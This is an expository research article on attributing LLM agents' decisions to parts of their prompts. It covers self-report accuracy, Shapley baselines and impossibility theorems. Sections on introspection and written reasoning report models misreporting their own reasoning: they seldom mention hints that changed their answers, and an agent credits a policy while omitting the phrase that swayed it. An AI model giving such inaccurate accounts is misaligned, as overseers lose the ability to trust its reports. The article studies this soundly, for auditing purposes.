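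Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much the same internal components contributed to both choosing and reporting. Accurate reporters averaged 0.34 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, while inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. This suggests that some accurate reports come from the same stored preferences that drive the choices. But the two groups overlap, so the measure cannot yet be used to certify an individual model, and they acknowledge that a model with a low score might report correctly through some unrelated mechanism.

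### Knowing a habit and observing a decision

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They doubt that it demonstrates introspection in the strong sense, in which a system represents its own internal states as such. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and the model could recite it without observing anything. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), however, attributes models' knowledge of their learned tendencies at least partly to an introspective mechanism.

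An agent's stored knowledge of its general habits is useful if it is accurate, so this dispute matters mainly for claims about a single decision. The models in the experiment reported weights without making a decision, so their reports could at best describe how they usually choose. Suppose a refund agent normally follows policy, but an odd phrase in one complaint changes its decision. If the agent reports its usual weights, it will attribute the decision to the policy line and omit the phrase.

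Without specific training, models' general knowledge of themselves is also patchy. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say about themselves with their measured behaviour on tests of tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models' self-reports in answer to abstract questions scored 0.04 on average, while a generic report scored 0.16. When models saw a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions scored 0.19, but an analyst with the same record scored 0.28. By contrast, the people in the study by Morris and colleagues knew their own weights better than observers did.

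A model's numerical answer may not measure the quantity it was asked about. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' numerical ratings of emotional states and found that the ratings were not specific to the state being asked about and depended little on whom the question was about. Influence weights may be easier to report than emotions, but the result is a reason not to trust a number just because it came in the requested format.

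Better training may help agents report their own weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues implant known behaviours in many copies of a model and use the copies as examples to train an add-on that makes models describe their own behaviour. The implanted behaviours provide correct answers to train on, which are otherwise scarce. Training models to report percentages would require implanting behaviours with known weights, as Plunkett and colleagues do.

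### What written reasoning leaves out

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a user may try to read the weights from that text. Researchers test such reasoning by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

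In the remaining cases, anyone who assigned percentages based on the model's reasoning would have given the hint 0%, although the answer would have been different without it. Similarly, if the refund agent's reasoning discussed only the policy line, an auditor might give that line all the credit, even though deleting the memory would lower the probability of a refund by 42 percentage points. A model can also cite a consideration that made no difference to its decision.

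These omissions do not contradict the results on known weights. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, studies of written reasoning usually test whether models mention an influence unprompted, whereas their experiment tested what models can report when asked. Reasoning might improve the reports. When Atkinson and colleagues let the largest Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate at the early stages of training where its immediate answers had been poor, though the team tested this in only one run.

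### From a policy to one decision

Harries defines a policy as a description of how a person's judgments relate to the available information over a set of cases. Even exactly correct fitted weights describe a policy in this sense. One of the diamonds in John and Edwards's first experiment shows how much a weight can differ from a share of a single judgment. The table applies their pricing rule to that diamond and ignores the random error.

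| Attribute | Rating | Share of total weight | Amount added, compared with a rating of 0 | Amount added, compared with an average rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 8.6 | 27% | 1,720 (46%) | +720 |
| Colour | 5.4 | 7% | 270 (7%) | +20 |
| Clarity | 8.9 | 13% | 890 (24%) | +390 |
| Carat | 2.1 | 53% | 840 (23%) | −1,160 |
| Total | | 100% | 3,720 (100%) | −30 |

Carat has 53% of the weight in the rule, but it supplies only 23% of this stone's price above the fixed 500 because the stone has a low carat rating. The stone is 30 cheaper than an average diamond, and carat accounts for 3,867% of that small difference. A student who reported a weight of 53% would be describing the rule correctly, but carat's share of this stone's price depends on the baseline chosen.

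The weights depend on the range of each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues rescale every attribute so that its weight represents the effect of going from the lowest value on offer to the highest. If the largest condo on the list is replaced by one big enough to double the range of sizes, the weight of size doubles too, even though the chooser values each square foot the same as before.

Even with a baseline, the weights divide influence uniquely among the factors only if the factors do not interact. The refund agent's honest report of 34% and 66% therefore holds in log-odds but does not determine the shares in probability.

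Morris and colleagues found that many decision makers do not add up weights. An agent might, for example, follow the policy whenever the policy covers a complaint, which happens 70% of the time, and otherwise repeat what it did in the most similar past case. If the agent reported "policy 70%, memory 30%", it would correctly describe how often each one decides the outcome. But the percentages would not apply to any single decision, because either the policy or the memory determines each one entirely.

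An agent's self-report is easier to check when it is a prediction. Instead of asking for a percentage, a tester can ask how likely the agent would be to issue the refund without the memory, then delete the memory and count the refunds over many runs. Some evidence suggests that models can learn to answer such questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues object that the model might just work out what it would do and report that, which requires no insight into its own states. The prediction would still be good enough for a tester who wants to know what the agent would do without the memory.

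## How the comparison case changes the percentages

Readers can tell what is being compared in "Deleting the memory lowers the probability of a refund from 92% to 50%", but not in "The memory's share was 28%". The 28% is the memory's Shapley share when the actual prompt is compared with one that has neither the memory nor the policy line. Other comparisons give very different shares, even though they use the same four probabilities, including 11/12 (about 0.917) for the actual prompt.

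| Comparison case | Probability of a refund in that case | Memory's share | Policy line's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.01 | 28% | 72% |
| Policy line only | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Memory only | 0.10 | 0% | 100% |
| An equal mix of "neither" and "policy line only" | 0.255 on average | 51% | 49% |

When the comparison prompt also contains the policy line, the line can't explain the difference in results, so the memory is credited with 100%. A company that puts the line in every prompt would have good reason to make this comparison. An engineer deciding whether to add the line to agents that already have the memory would instead compare the actual prompt with "memory only", and the line would be credited with 100%. The results for Sober's corn plant were just as contradictory when the plants around it changed.

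The attribution bounds of 10% to 46% assume one fixed baseline, so they don't limit how much the memory's share can change between baselines. The share also depends on the baseline when measured in log-odds, where it is about 34% compared with a prompt that has neither factor and still 100% compared with one that has the policy line.

Analysts often use a mix of comparison cases, as in the last row. Merrick and Taly proved that the Shapley values for a mix are the averages of the values for the individual cases. The memory gets 25.3 points in one comparison and 41.7 in the other, so its average is 33.5, or 51% of the average difference of 66.2. Averages can hide large effects that cancel out. When Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a bicycle-rental model, the hour of the day had an average effect of 3 rentals and the temperature had an average effect of 47. Yet in more than 60%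 of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest effect of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

### Where the baseline enters each method

*Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, starts at a baseline input and moves gradually to the actual one. It needs inputs made of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels. It can also work on prompts, because a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The score of input i is

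IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline and f is the model's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The expression in square brackets is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with input i at each point on that line. The integral averages these gradients, and the formula multiplies the average by the first bracket, which is the change in input i from x′ to x.

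*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) explains why the gradient at the actual input isn't enough to measure a pixel's importance. An image classifier's output often rises early on the path from the baseline to the input and then levels off, so near the end even important pixels have small gradients. Whichever baseline the analyst picks, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, therefore can't show which baseline is right.

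The formula also gives zero to any input that equals its baseline value. Sturmfels and colleagues found that with an all-black image as the baseline, black pixels got no credit, even when they were part of a killer whale that the model had correctly identified. They describe a similar problem in medicine, where a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but gets a score of zero if the baseline is also zero. They also tried blurred images and random noise as baselines, and each had drawbacks. Averaging over many random baselines avoids choosing a single one, but the analyst then has to choose the distribution to draw them from.

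SHAP, the most popular software for estimating Shapley values, fills in absent features from a set of comparison cases called background data. Merrick and Taly show how much the choice of comparison cases matters with an imaginary moving company whose program recommends an applicant only if he is a man and a good lifter. The program treats the two conditions alike. For a man who lifts well, four published methods give his sex about 6%, 10%, 14% and 50% of the credit, although all four use Shapley's formula. The first three figures are low because 90% of the applicants are men, so being a man hardly distinguishes him from the comparison cases. The 50% comes from a method that treats every combination of sex and lifting ability as equally common. A company could therefore exclude every woman and still publish an explanation that gives sex only 6% of the credit.

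For language models, the baseline is often an empty prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) measures contributions from the model's response to an empty string, not from zero, because an empty string is still a valid input. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the instruction ("Classify sentiment") and empties only the text to be classified. For the refund agent, a completely empty prompt would also leave out the customer's complaint. If the agent never gives a refund without a complaint, the complaint's Shapley share is 44.6%, the policy line's is 38.6%, and the memory's falls from 28% to 16.8%.

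### What to put in the memory's place

A tester who wants to take the memory out of a prompt has several options, and each answers a different question.

| What replaces the memory of past refunds | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | What would the agent do without this memory? |
| A placeholder, such as blank tokens | What would it do if it couldn't read this memory? |
| A neutral rewording, such as "The customer has written before" | What does the mention of refunds add? |
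| Memories sampled from those likely to appear there | How does this memory differ in effect from a typical one? |
| The opposite, such as a memory of past refusals | How much depends on whether the memory favours refunds or refusals? |

The choice of comparison case can change the shares a lot. Suppose we replace the real memory with a memory of refusals, and the agent then gives a refund 20% of the time with the policy line and never without it. The real memory's Shapley share is 45% when the comparison prompt has the memory of refusals and no policy line, up from 28% with deletion. Some of that credit reflects how strongly a memory of refusals discourages the agent, although the actual prompt never contained one.

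*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) compares deleting a word from a film review with replacing it with an antonym. A separate classifier measured how much each change shifted the review's sentiment. In tests with Mistral-7B, a small open model, deleting a random word changed the probability of the original sentiment by an average of 0.133, and replacing it with an antonym by 0.201. For words that GPT-4o mini had picked as important, the figures were 0.417 and 0.482.

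When Amara and colleagues tried to block harmful requests, deleting the word that their best method identified cut the success rate of attacks from 46% to 24%, while replacing it with an antonym cut the rate only to 31%. Many nouns, such as "drug", have no antonym, so the program often inserted a random word instead, which tended to leave the harmful intent intact. A tester therefore can't assume that replacing a word with its opposite always has the largest effect.

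Amara and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write neutral replacements. These keep the sentence grammatical, which deletion often doesn't, but the researchers concede that true neutrality is hard to define. A seemingly neutral sentence such as "The customer has written before" might make the agent more generous by suggesting that the customer is loyal.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares each token with alternatives weighted by the model's own probabilities. A token's score is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the reply given the full prompt. The denominator is the average probability of the reply over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by the model's probability for each token given the rest of the prompt. Researchers don't have to choose a replacement word with this method.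 But if the rest of the prompt makes a word almost certain, nearly all the weight falls on that word, so its score is close to zero however much the reply depends on it.

### Prompts unlike any the model normally sees

Removing part of a prompt can leave text of a kind that is rare or absent in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual, and the method will attribute that change to the removed part. Shapley values are especially prone to this error because they are calculated from every combination of factors, including many with most of the prompt missing.

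In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model scores "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. To find out how much of that difference comes from "gorgeous" and "seductive", a tester can delete the other words. The score becomes 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the difference. If the tester instead replaces the other words with words from other reviews, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61, so the two words preserve 39% of the difference.

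They then ran a larger test on seven language models and four tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention from the model and checked whether these preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen tokens did better than the random ones 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the rest of the text, but only 42.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, when they replaced it. Switching between deletion and replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. Most differences were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on short texts where deletion gave the higher figure. The experiment tested which tokens matter, not the exact size of their shares, which is probably more sensitive to the method of removal.

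Placeholders can disrupt a model even more than deletion. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random passages from a model by giving every token in them the same average embedding. This lowered the log-probability of the reply by 1.70 nats per token, dividing the typical probability of each token by about 5.5, whichever passage was hidden. Blank tokens lowered it by only 0.03 nats, or about 3% in probability. With video and audio, however, the two kinds of replacement gave similar results. A tester can make the same check on an agent by replacing an irrelevant passage of about the same length as the memory. If that also lowers the probability of a refund by 40 points, the 42-point drop from replacing the memory is very little evidence of the memory's influence.

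Researchers disagree about whether to use the mask token, a placeholder that some models learn to fill in during training, as the comparison case. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends it as a way to remove a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for integrated gradients, but only because its model had filled in masks many times in training. Most current models only predict the next token, so they have no such trained baseline, and Basu and Chakraborty avoided masks for these models because the masks produced degenerate outputs. The case for a mask is therefore strong only if the model was trained to fill masks in.

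Image models have a similar problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how fast a model's output fell as they replaced the highest-scoring pixels. The ranking depended heavily on what they replaced the pixels with. None of the standard replacements both removed the information and kept the image natural. The model still confidently identified an object in some images made only of the replacement.

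One response is to look for a correct baseline instead of choosing one. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose that an input's baseline should switch off every joint effect that involves the input, without creating new ones. Their example is the function w(p − 2)(q − 3) with p = 3 and q = 4, so the output is w. The output is zero if p = 2 or q = 3, so these are natural values for "absent", and using them as baselines gives each input a Shapley value of w/2. If both baselines are 1, the baseline output is 2w, and the Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q. This criterion could help a tester choose between blank tokens and an average embedding. It can't settle whether a manager should compare the agent with one that has no memory or with one that remembers refusals, because that depends on what the manager wants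 to know.

With agents, deleting a whole memory entry may leave an ordinary prompt, because many prompts contain no memory, for example when a customer is new. Deleting a tool's reply is riskier, because it leaves an unanswered tool request in the history.

Integrated gradients has a further difficulty with text, because its path runs through embeddings that lie between the baseline and a real token and don't correspond to any word. The method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* also requires tokens to be partly absent. The paper reports that researchers have no consensus on how to make a token partly absent, and its method does so by reducing how much the model can attend to the token.

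### Factors that usually appear together

Methods that fill in absent factors from past cases also differ in whether they preserve the correlations between factors. *Conditional* replacement preserves them by drawing an absent factor only from cases that match the remaining factors. *Interventional* replacement draws it without regard to the remaining factors.

Suppose the company's software adds a "returning customer" label to every prompt that contains the memory of refunds, and to no others. The agent ignores the label. All prompts contain the policy line, and half also contain the memory and the label. The average probability of a refund is 71%, compared with 92% when the memory is present, so there are 21 points to divide between the memory and the label. Under conditional replacement, a prompt with the label must also contain the memory, so each appears to raise the probability by 21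 points and each gets half the credit. Under interventional replacement, the program keeps the label and chooses at random, independently of the label, whether to include the memory. The label then makes no difference, and the memory gets 100% of the credit.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a two-feature example of this kind to argue for interventional replacement. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so an input's effect should be measured by setting that input and leaving the others alone. The inventors of SHAP had proposed conditional replacement and used interventional replacement as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional replacement is the correct method.

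Sundararajan and Najmi showed in 2020 that the problem also occurs with real data. They trained a simple model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, but it used only three. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. No two patients now had the same value for any feature, so each feature alone identified the patient and received all the credit whenever it came first in the ordering. The same failure could occur with logs of an agent's prompts, because two customers rarely word a complaint identically.

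Conditional replacement still has defenders. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a feature the model doesn't use should get credit for indirect influence when it carries information about features the model does use. Merrick and Taly find such credit paradoxical. An auditor, however, might want to know that refunds go mainly to returning customers even though the agent ignores the returning-customer label. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the two kinds of replacement depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the model or the data.

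Interventional replacement has a drawback too, since it can create impossible cases. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. It argues that such cases may not matter to someone studying the model itself, and that regulators may even want to know how a model handles them. They matter more when the aim is to explain the larger system in which the model works.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which follows the causal relations among the factors and separates direct from indirect contributions. Suppose the policy line causes the refund agent to look up the memory. Removing the line then also removes the memory, so the probability falls by 91 points instead of 82. The additional 9 points are part of the line's indirect effect.

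Interventional replacement is the better choice for percentage influence claims, provided that the tester checks for impossible prompts. If the agent ignored the label, the label did not influence its decision to issue the refund. Conditional replacement could still give the label a 50% share, but only because the label and the memory tend to occur together.

### When the question fixes the baseline

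A percentage that depends on a baseline can still be meaningful. Janzing and colleagues say it makes sense to ask how far an input was responsible for an output only after someone specifies what the input should have been instead. Merrick and Taly think the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison cases deliberately. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, not with the whole class.

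They tested this idea on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave one rejected applicant a risk of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received about three-quarters of the difference, while income, credit score and the ratio of debt to income received almost nothing. When the comparison was with accepted applications, whose average risk was 0.05, the number of recently opened accounts received half and those three features together received about a third. Applicants who want to know how they differ from successful ones need the second set of figures. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the comparison case can have the same age as the applicant, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit.

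The same approach works for the agent that refunded a customer who had only asked about a late parcel. To answer "Why a refund and not a status update?", the analyst looks at similar messages that got a status update. But the question leaves open what else was in those prompts, and the memory's share depends on that. Using the probabilities in the refund table, the memory's share is 100% if all the comparison prompts contain the policy line but not the memory, 75% if 80% of them do and the rest contain neither, and 28% if none of them contains either. The analyst therefore has to find the actual cases to get a single baseline.

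A percentage reported without its baseline is meaningful only if the reader can work out which comparison it came from. A manager who asks why the agent refunded this customer but not yesterday's has supplied the comparison. Readers can't identify the comparison from a log entry such as "memory: 28%", or from an agent's own estimate unless the user asked for a particular comparison. Different baselines would have justified 0%, 17%, 45%, 51%, 75% or 100% for the same memory. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for publishing attributions so that readers can see the assumptions behind the scores.

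Even with a stated baseline, if the two prompts differ in several factors, we still have to divide the joint effect among them. If the prompts differ only in the memory, its share is 100% whether it raised the probability of a refund by 42 percentage points or by one.

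## What the impossibility theorems prove

Once an analyst has stated the baseline and divided the credit, readers usually want to draw conclusions about the agent from the result. For example, they may expect that changing a factor with a large share would change the decision. Since 2022, researchers have proved several theorems about when such inferences fail. The best known is in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) and covers both integrated gradients and the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

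### Three agents with the same score

Suppose a refund agent's decision depends only on how many days late a parcel is. One customer's parcel is 10 days late, and the baseline is a parcel that arrived on time. The table gives the probability of a refund for three hypothetical agents. The probability changes at a steady rate between the values shown.

| Agent | 0 days late | 6 days late | 10 days late (actual) | 11 days late | Score for the delay |
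|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 60% | 65% | 50 points |
| B | 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50 points |
| C | 10% | 80% | 60% | 55% | 50 points |

The theorem assumes completeness, and the delay is the only factor, so the delay gets all 50 points with each agent. But waiting another day would improve the customer's chance of a refund with agent A, would not improve it with agent B, and would reduce it with agent C.

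Adding more factors doesn't help, because the theorem also requires linearity. Here that means that if the factors in a model don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. Suppose the price of the order adds 20 points to the probability in all three agents, whatever the delay. The delay still scores 50 points out of a total of 70, so its share is 71% in all three.

These agents have no joint effect to divide, so the difficulty is separate from the dispute over interactions. Leave-one-out effects would also give the delay 50 points. The score compares the agent's behaviour at 0 days with its behaviour at 10 days, but the customer wants to know what happens just after day 10.

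Agents that behave identically near the actual case can also get different scores. Suppose a fourth agent matches agent A from day 9 to day 11 but refunds 55% of customers whose parcels arrive on time. The delay then scores 5 points instead of 50, although waiting another day would help the customer just as much as with agent A.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat such inferences as statistical tests. A tester who sees only the attribution chooses between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near a particular input. The null hypothesis might be that small changes in the delay make no difference, as with agent B, and the alternative that they make a substantial difference, as with agents A and C. A test h converts the attribution into a probability of choosing the alternative.

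*Specificity* is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the test chooses the alternative when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, so a test has a sensitivity of 90% only if it reaches 90% for every model that fits the alternative. For any complete and linear attribution method and any test, the theorem states that

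specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

By the theorem, a tester's guaranteed sensitivity and guaranteed specificity can't add up to more than 100%, so a tester who wants a guaranteed specificity of 90% can't have a guaranteed sensitivity above 10%. A biased coin can reach this limit. If it lands on "makes a difference" 30% of the time regardless of the model, its sensitivity is 30% and its specificity is 70%.

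The three agents show why. When the score is 50, the test returns "makes a difference" with some probability h(50), which is the same for agents A and B because the test can't distinguish them. Agent B fits the null hypothesis, so specificity is at most 1 − h(50). Agent A fits the alternative, so sensitivity is at most h(50), and the two can sum to at most 1.

The harder part of the proof is showing that pairs like A and B always exist, whatever the method and however many features the model has. Bilodeau and colleagues do this by constructing models with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. In the example, one can make agent C's graph fall more steeply after day 6 and adjust it elsewhere so that the delay still scores 50 points. The models only need to be able to represent piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments like those of the three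 agents. Neural networks can do this if they use ReLUs, common components that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged.

The delay's 50 points correctly describe the difference between an on-time parcel and one that is 10 days late, and the theorem doesn't imply that the scores are random or wrong. But the tester can't safely infer from them how the agent responds to smaller changes around day 10. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this kind of question because people use attributions to answer it. For example, loan applicants may want to know whether a higher income would lower their predicted risk of default, and engineers may want to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

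Many parts of an agent's prompt, such as prices, dates and the wording of a memory, can take more than two values. An analyst who compares the agent's decisions with and without its memory of past refunds has tested only two of a very large number of possible prompts. An engineer can't use the resulting percentage to predict what the agent would do if someone toned down one sentence of the memory.

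Completeness makes shares add up to 100%, so most percentage influence claims about factors of this kind fall within the theorem's scope. In practice, software can fail to achieve completeness. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through only some of its internal sub-networks. The scores did not reliably add up to the change in output, because the selection of sub-networks could change along the path from the baseline to the actual prompt. The discrepancy shrank substantially when Nguyen kept the selection fixed. The theorem doesn't apply to scores that fail to add up, but such scores can't be read as shares of the total effect.

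### Trained networks and direct questions

A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice if the models it concerns never occurred, so Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on datasets that included wine-quality ratings and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They calculated SHAP values and integrated gradients, then compared what these scores implied with the networks' actual behaviour. The recourse task was to determine whether the output rose or fell as a feature increased, and the spurious-features task was to determine whether the output changed with the feature at all.

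The sensitivity and specificity pairs lay close to the line that random guessing would produce. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other. If the output rises with the feature in 70% of cases, always answering "rises" is right 70% of the time. These networks were trained on real data and not designed to defeat attribution, so the result is harder to dismiss than the theorem alone. But it applies to two questions about small changes, and the networks were much simpler than an LLM agent.

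Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a positive result: a tester who asks a precise question can answer it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature near the actual input, the tester tries n nearby values and looks for a change. Let δ be how far from the actual value the tester looks, L the most that the output can change per unit of the feature, and ε the scale of variation that the test should detect. Then there is a test with

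specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

To reach a sensitivity of 95%, the test needs 29 evaluations if 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 299 if it is 0.01, and about 30,000 if it is 0.0001. Detecting a small variation in a model that can change abruptly therefore takes many evaluations. The formula also assumes that the tester knows L and can read the output exactly. If the tester can only estimate the probability of a refund by counting refunds, chance differences between the counts could look like a response to the feature.

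A factor that is either present or absent has no nearby values to search. Measuring how deleting the memory affects the refund agent requires only two probabilities, one with the memory and one without it.

### Two agents with the same shares

The theorem doesn't directly cover the memory and the policy line, because its proof relies on changing the model's behaviour at other values of a feature, and a factor that is either present or absent has no other values. If the memory were the only factor, completeness would make its score equal to the effect of deleting it. The same holds for several factors that don't interact. But a similar failure occurs when factors interact.

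Compare the refund agent with a second agent that gives refunds more often when its prompt contains only one of the two factors.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither factor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability with memory only | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probability with policy line only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability with both | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Shapley shares (memory, policy line) | 28%, 72% | 28%, 72% |
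| Effect of deleting the memory | −42 points | −2 points |
| Effect of deleting the policy line | −82 points | −42 points |

In the first agent, the memory adds 9 points if it comes first and 42 if it comes second. In the second agent, it adds 49 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. The average is 25.5 in both agents. Raising the two middle probabilities by 40 points each increases a factor's effect by 40 when it comes first and reduces it by 40 when it comes second, so neither factor's Shapley value changes.

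An engineer who reads "memory: 28%" therefore can't tell whether deleting the memory would nearly halve the probability of a refund or barely affect it. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because the shares on that scale are 34% and 66% for both agents. Reporting the probabilities for the empty and full prompts doesn't help either, because those are also the same for both agents.

The argument of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to these two agents almost unchanged. Suppose a test uses only the Shapley values to decide whether deleting the memory would lower the probability by at least 10 points. The test must treat both agents alike because their Shapley values are the same, but the correct answer is yes for the first and no for the second. So for this question too, the test's specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity.

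The shares do rule out some possibilities. If the probability is 0.01 with the empty prompt and 0.917 with the full prompt, a Shapley share of 28% for the memory means that deleting it could do anything from lowering the probability by 52 percentage points to raising it by 8. A share of 72% for the policy line means that deleting it would lower the probability by between 32 and 92 points, so a reader who knows those two probabilities can conclude that deleting the line would matter. For a factor like the delay, a score gives no such minimum, because the agent's response can be flat around the actual value whatever the score.

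Weitze's attribution bounds also differ between the two agents. The memory's share lies between 10% and 46% for the first agent and between 2% and 54% for the second. The second range is wider because that agent's two factors largely duplicate each other, which leaves the analyst more joint effect to divide.

### More scores for each factor

With two factors, an analyst can solve the problem by reporting each factor's effect when added alone and its effect when removed from the full prompt. These effects and the probability for the empty prompt determine the whole table. With more factors, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of scores. Ten factors have ten Shapley values but 1,023 combinations with at least one factor present.

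Semivalues are scoring rules that average a factor's effects over sets of other factors, with weights that depend only on the size of each set. They include Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) proves that, with four or more factors, two different tables can match on every factor's score under every semivalue, so an analyst cannot always recover the table even by using all of these rules at once. This can happen even in *convex* tables, where a factor never adds less when more of the others are present.

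In a hypothetical example, a customer claims a refund for two broken items and sends a receipt and a photograph for each. With none of these files, each of two agents, X and Y, gives a refund 10% of the time. Agent X's refund probability rises by 40 percentage points for each receipt that comes with the photograph of the same item. Agent Y has the labels mixed up, so its probability rises by 40 points for each receipt that comes with the photograph of the other item. With all four files, both agents give a refund 90% of the time. Each file has a Shapley share of 25% in both agents, and deleting any one file lowers the probability to 50%.

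But if someone deletes the first item's receipt and photograph, agent X still has the pair for the second item, so its probability is 50%. Agent Y has no pair it recognises, so its probability is 10%. No semivalue shows this difference, because each file belongs to exactly one pair in both agents, and the scores don't record which files are paired.

According to *What Semivalues Cannot See*, one can recover the full table by also using weighted versions of the Shapley value, which treat some factors differently from others. But this requires as many independent scores as there are combinations, so publishing the table would be simpler.

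Other results concern functions whose inputs and output are all yes or no. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in none of the minimal rules that guarantee the decision. It lists several ways Shapley values can mislead, such as giving a relevant feature a value of zero or an irrelevant feature the largest value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.75% of the functions in one comparison.

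Suppose an agent always gives a refund if a manager has approved it. Without approval, it gives a refund unless the prompt contains a fraud warning. When a prompt contains both the approval and the warning, the agent gives the refund. The approval guarantees this result, so the warning is irrelevant in the sense above. But if the comparison cases are all four possible prompts, weighted equally, the Shapley shares are 150% for the approval and −50% for the warning.

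A defender can answer that −50% is reasonable, because the warning does discourage refunds in other prompts, and the approval deserves extra credit for overcoming it. Under the paper's definition, relevance depends only on what guaranteed this decision, while the Shapley value also depends on the other prompts. The result is a serious objection if a reader takes the −50% to mean that removing the warning would have changed this decision, because the decision would have been the same without it.

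### Advice that has to jump

People affected by a decision often want to know what they could do to change it. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, ask whether an attribution can always give such advice. They consider two requirements. *Recourse sensitivity* means that if a user could get a good enough result through a change within their reach, the attribution must point towards such a change. *Robustness* means that the attribution must vary continuously, so that people in nearly identical situations get nearly identical explanations.

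Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for almost any way of measuring what the user wants, there is a model for which no attribution method can meet both requirements. The theorem doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it also covers methods whose scores are not designed to add up to a specified total.

Their example is the function f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. If x is above 0.75, only an increase in x works. If x is below −0.75, only a decrease works. Between those values, either works. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and there it gives the user no direction, although both directions would work.

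Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a program that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, every method they tried, including SHAP and integrated gradients, gave every pixel the same score. Changing all the pixels equally would not have increased the contrast, but darkening only the background would have made the picture acceptable.

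When the two requirements conflict, they recommend giving up robustness, because the explanation is meant to help the user. They also suggest listing all the changes that would work instead of combining them into one set of scores. The requirements don't always conflict. For example, they are compatible if the model is linear, or if the user wants a particular result and the inputs that produce it form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two such inputs also produces that result.

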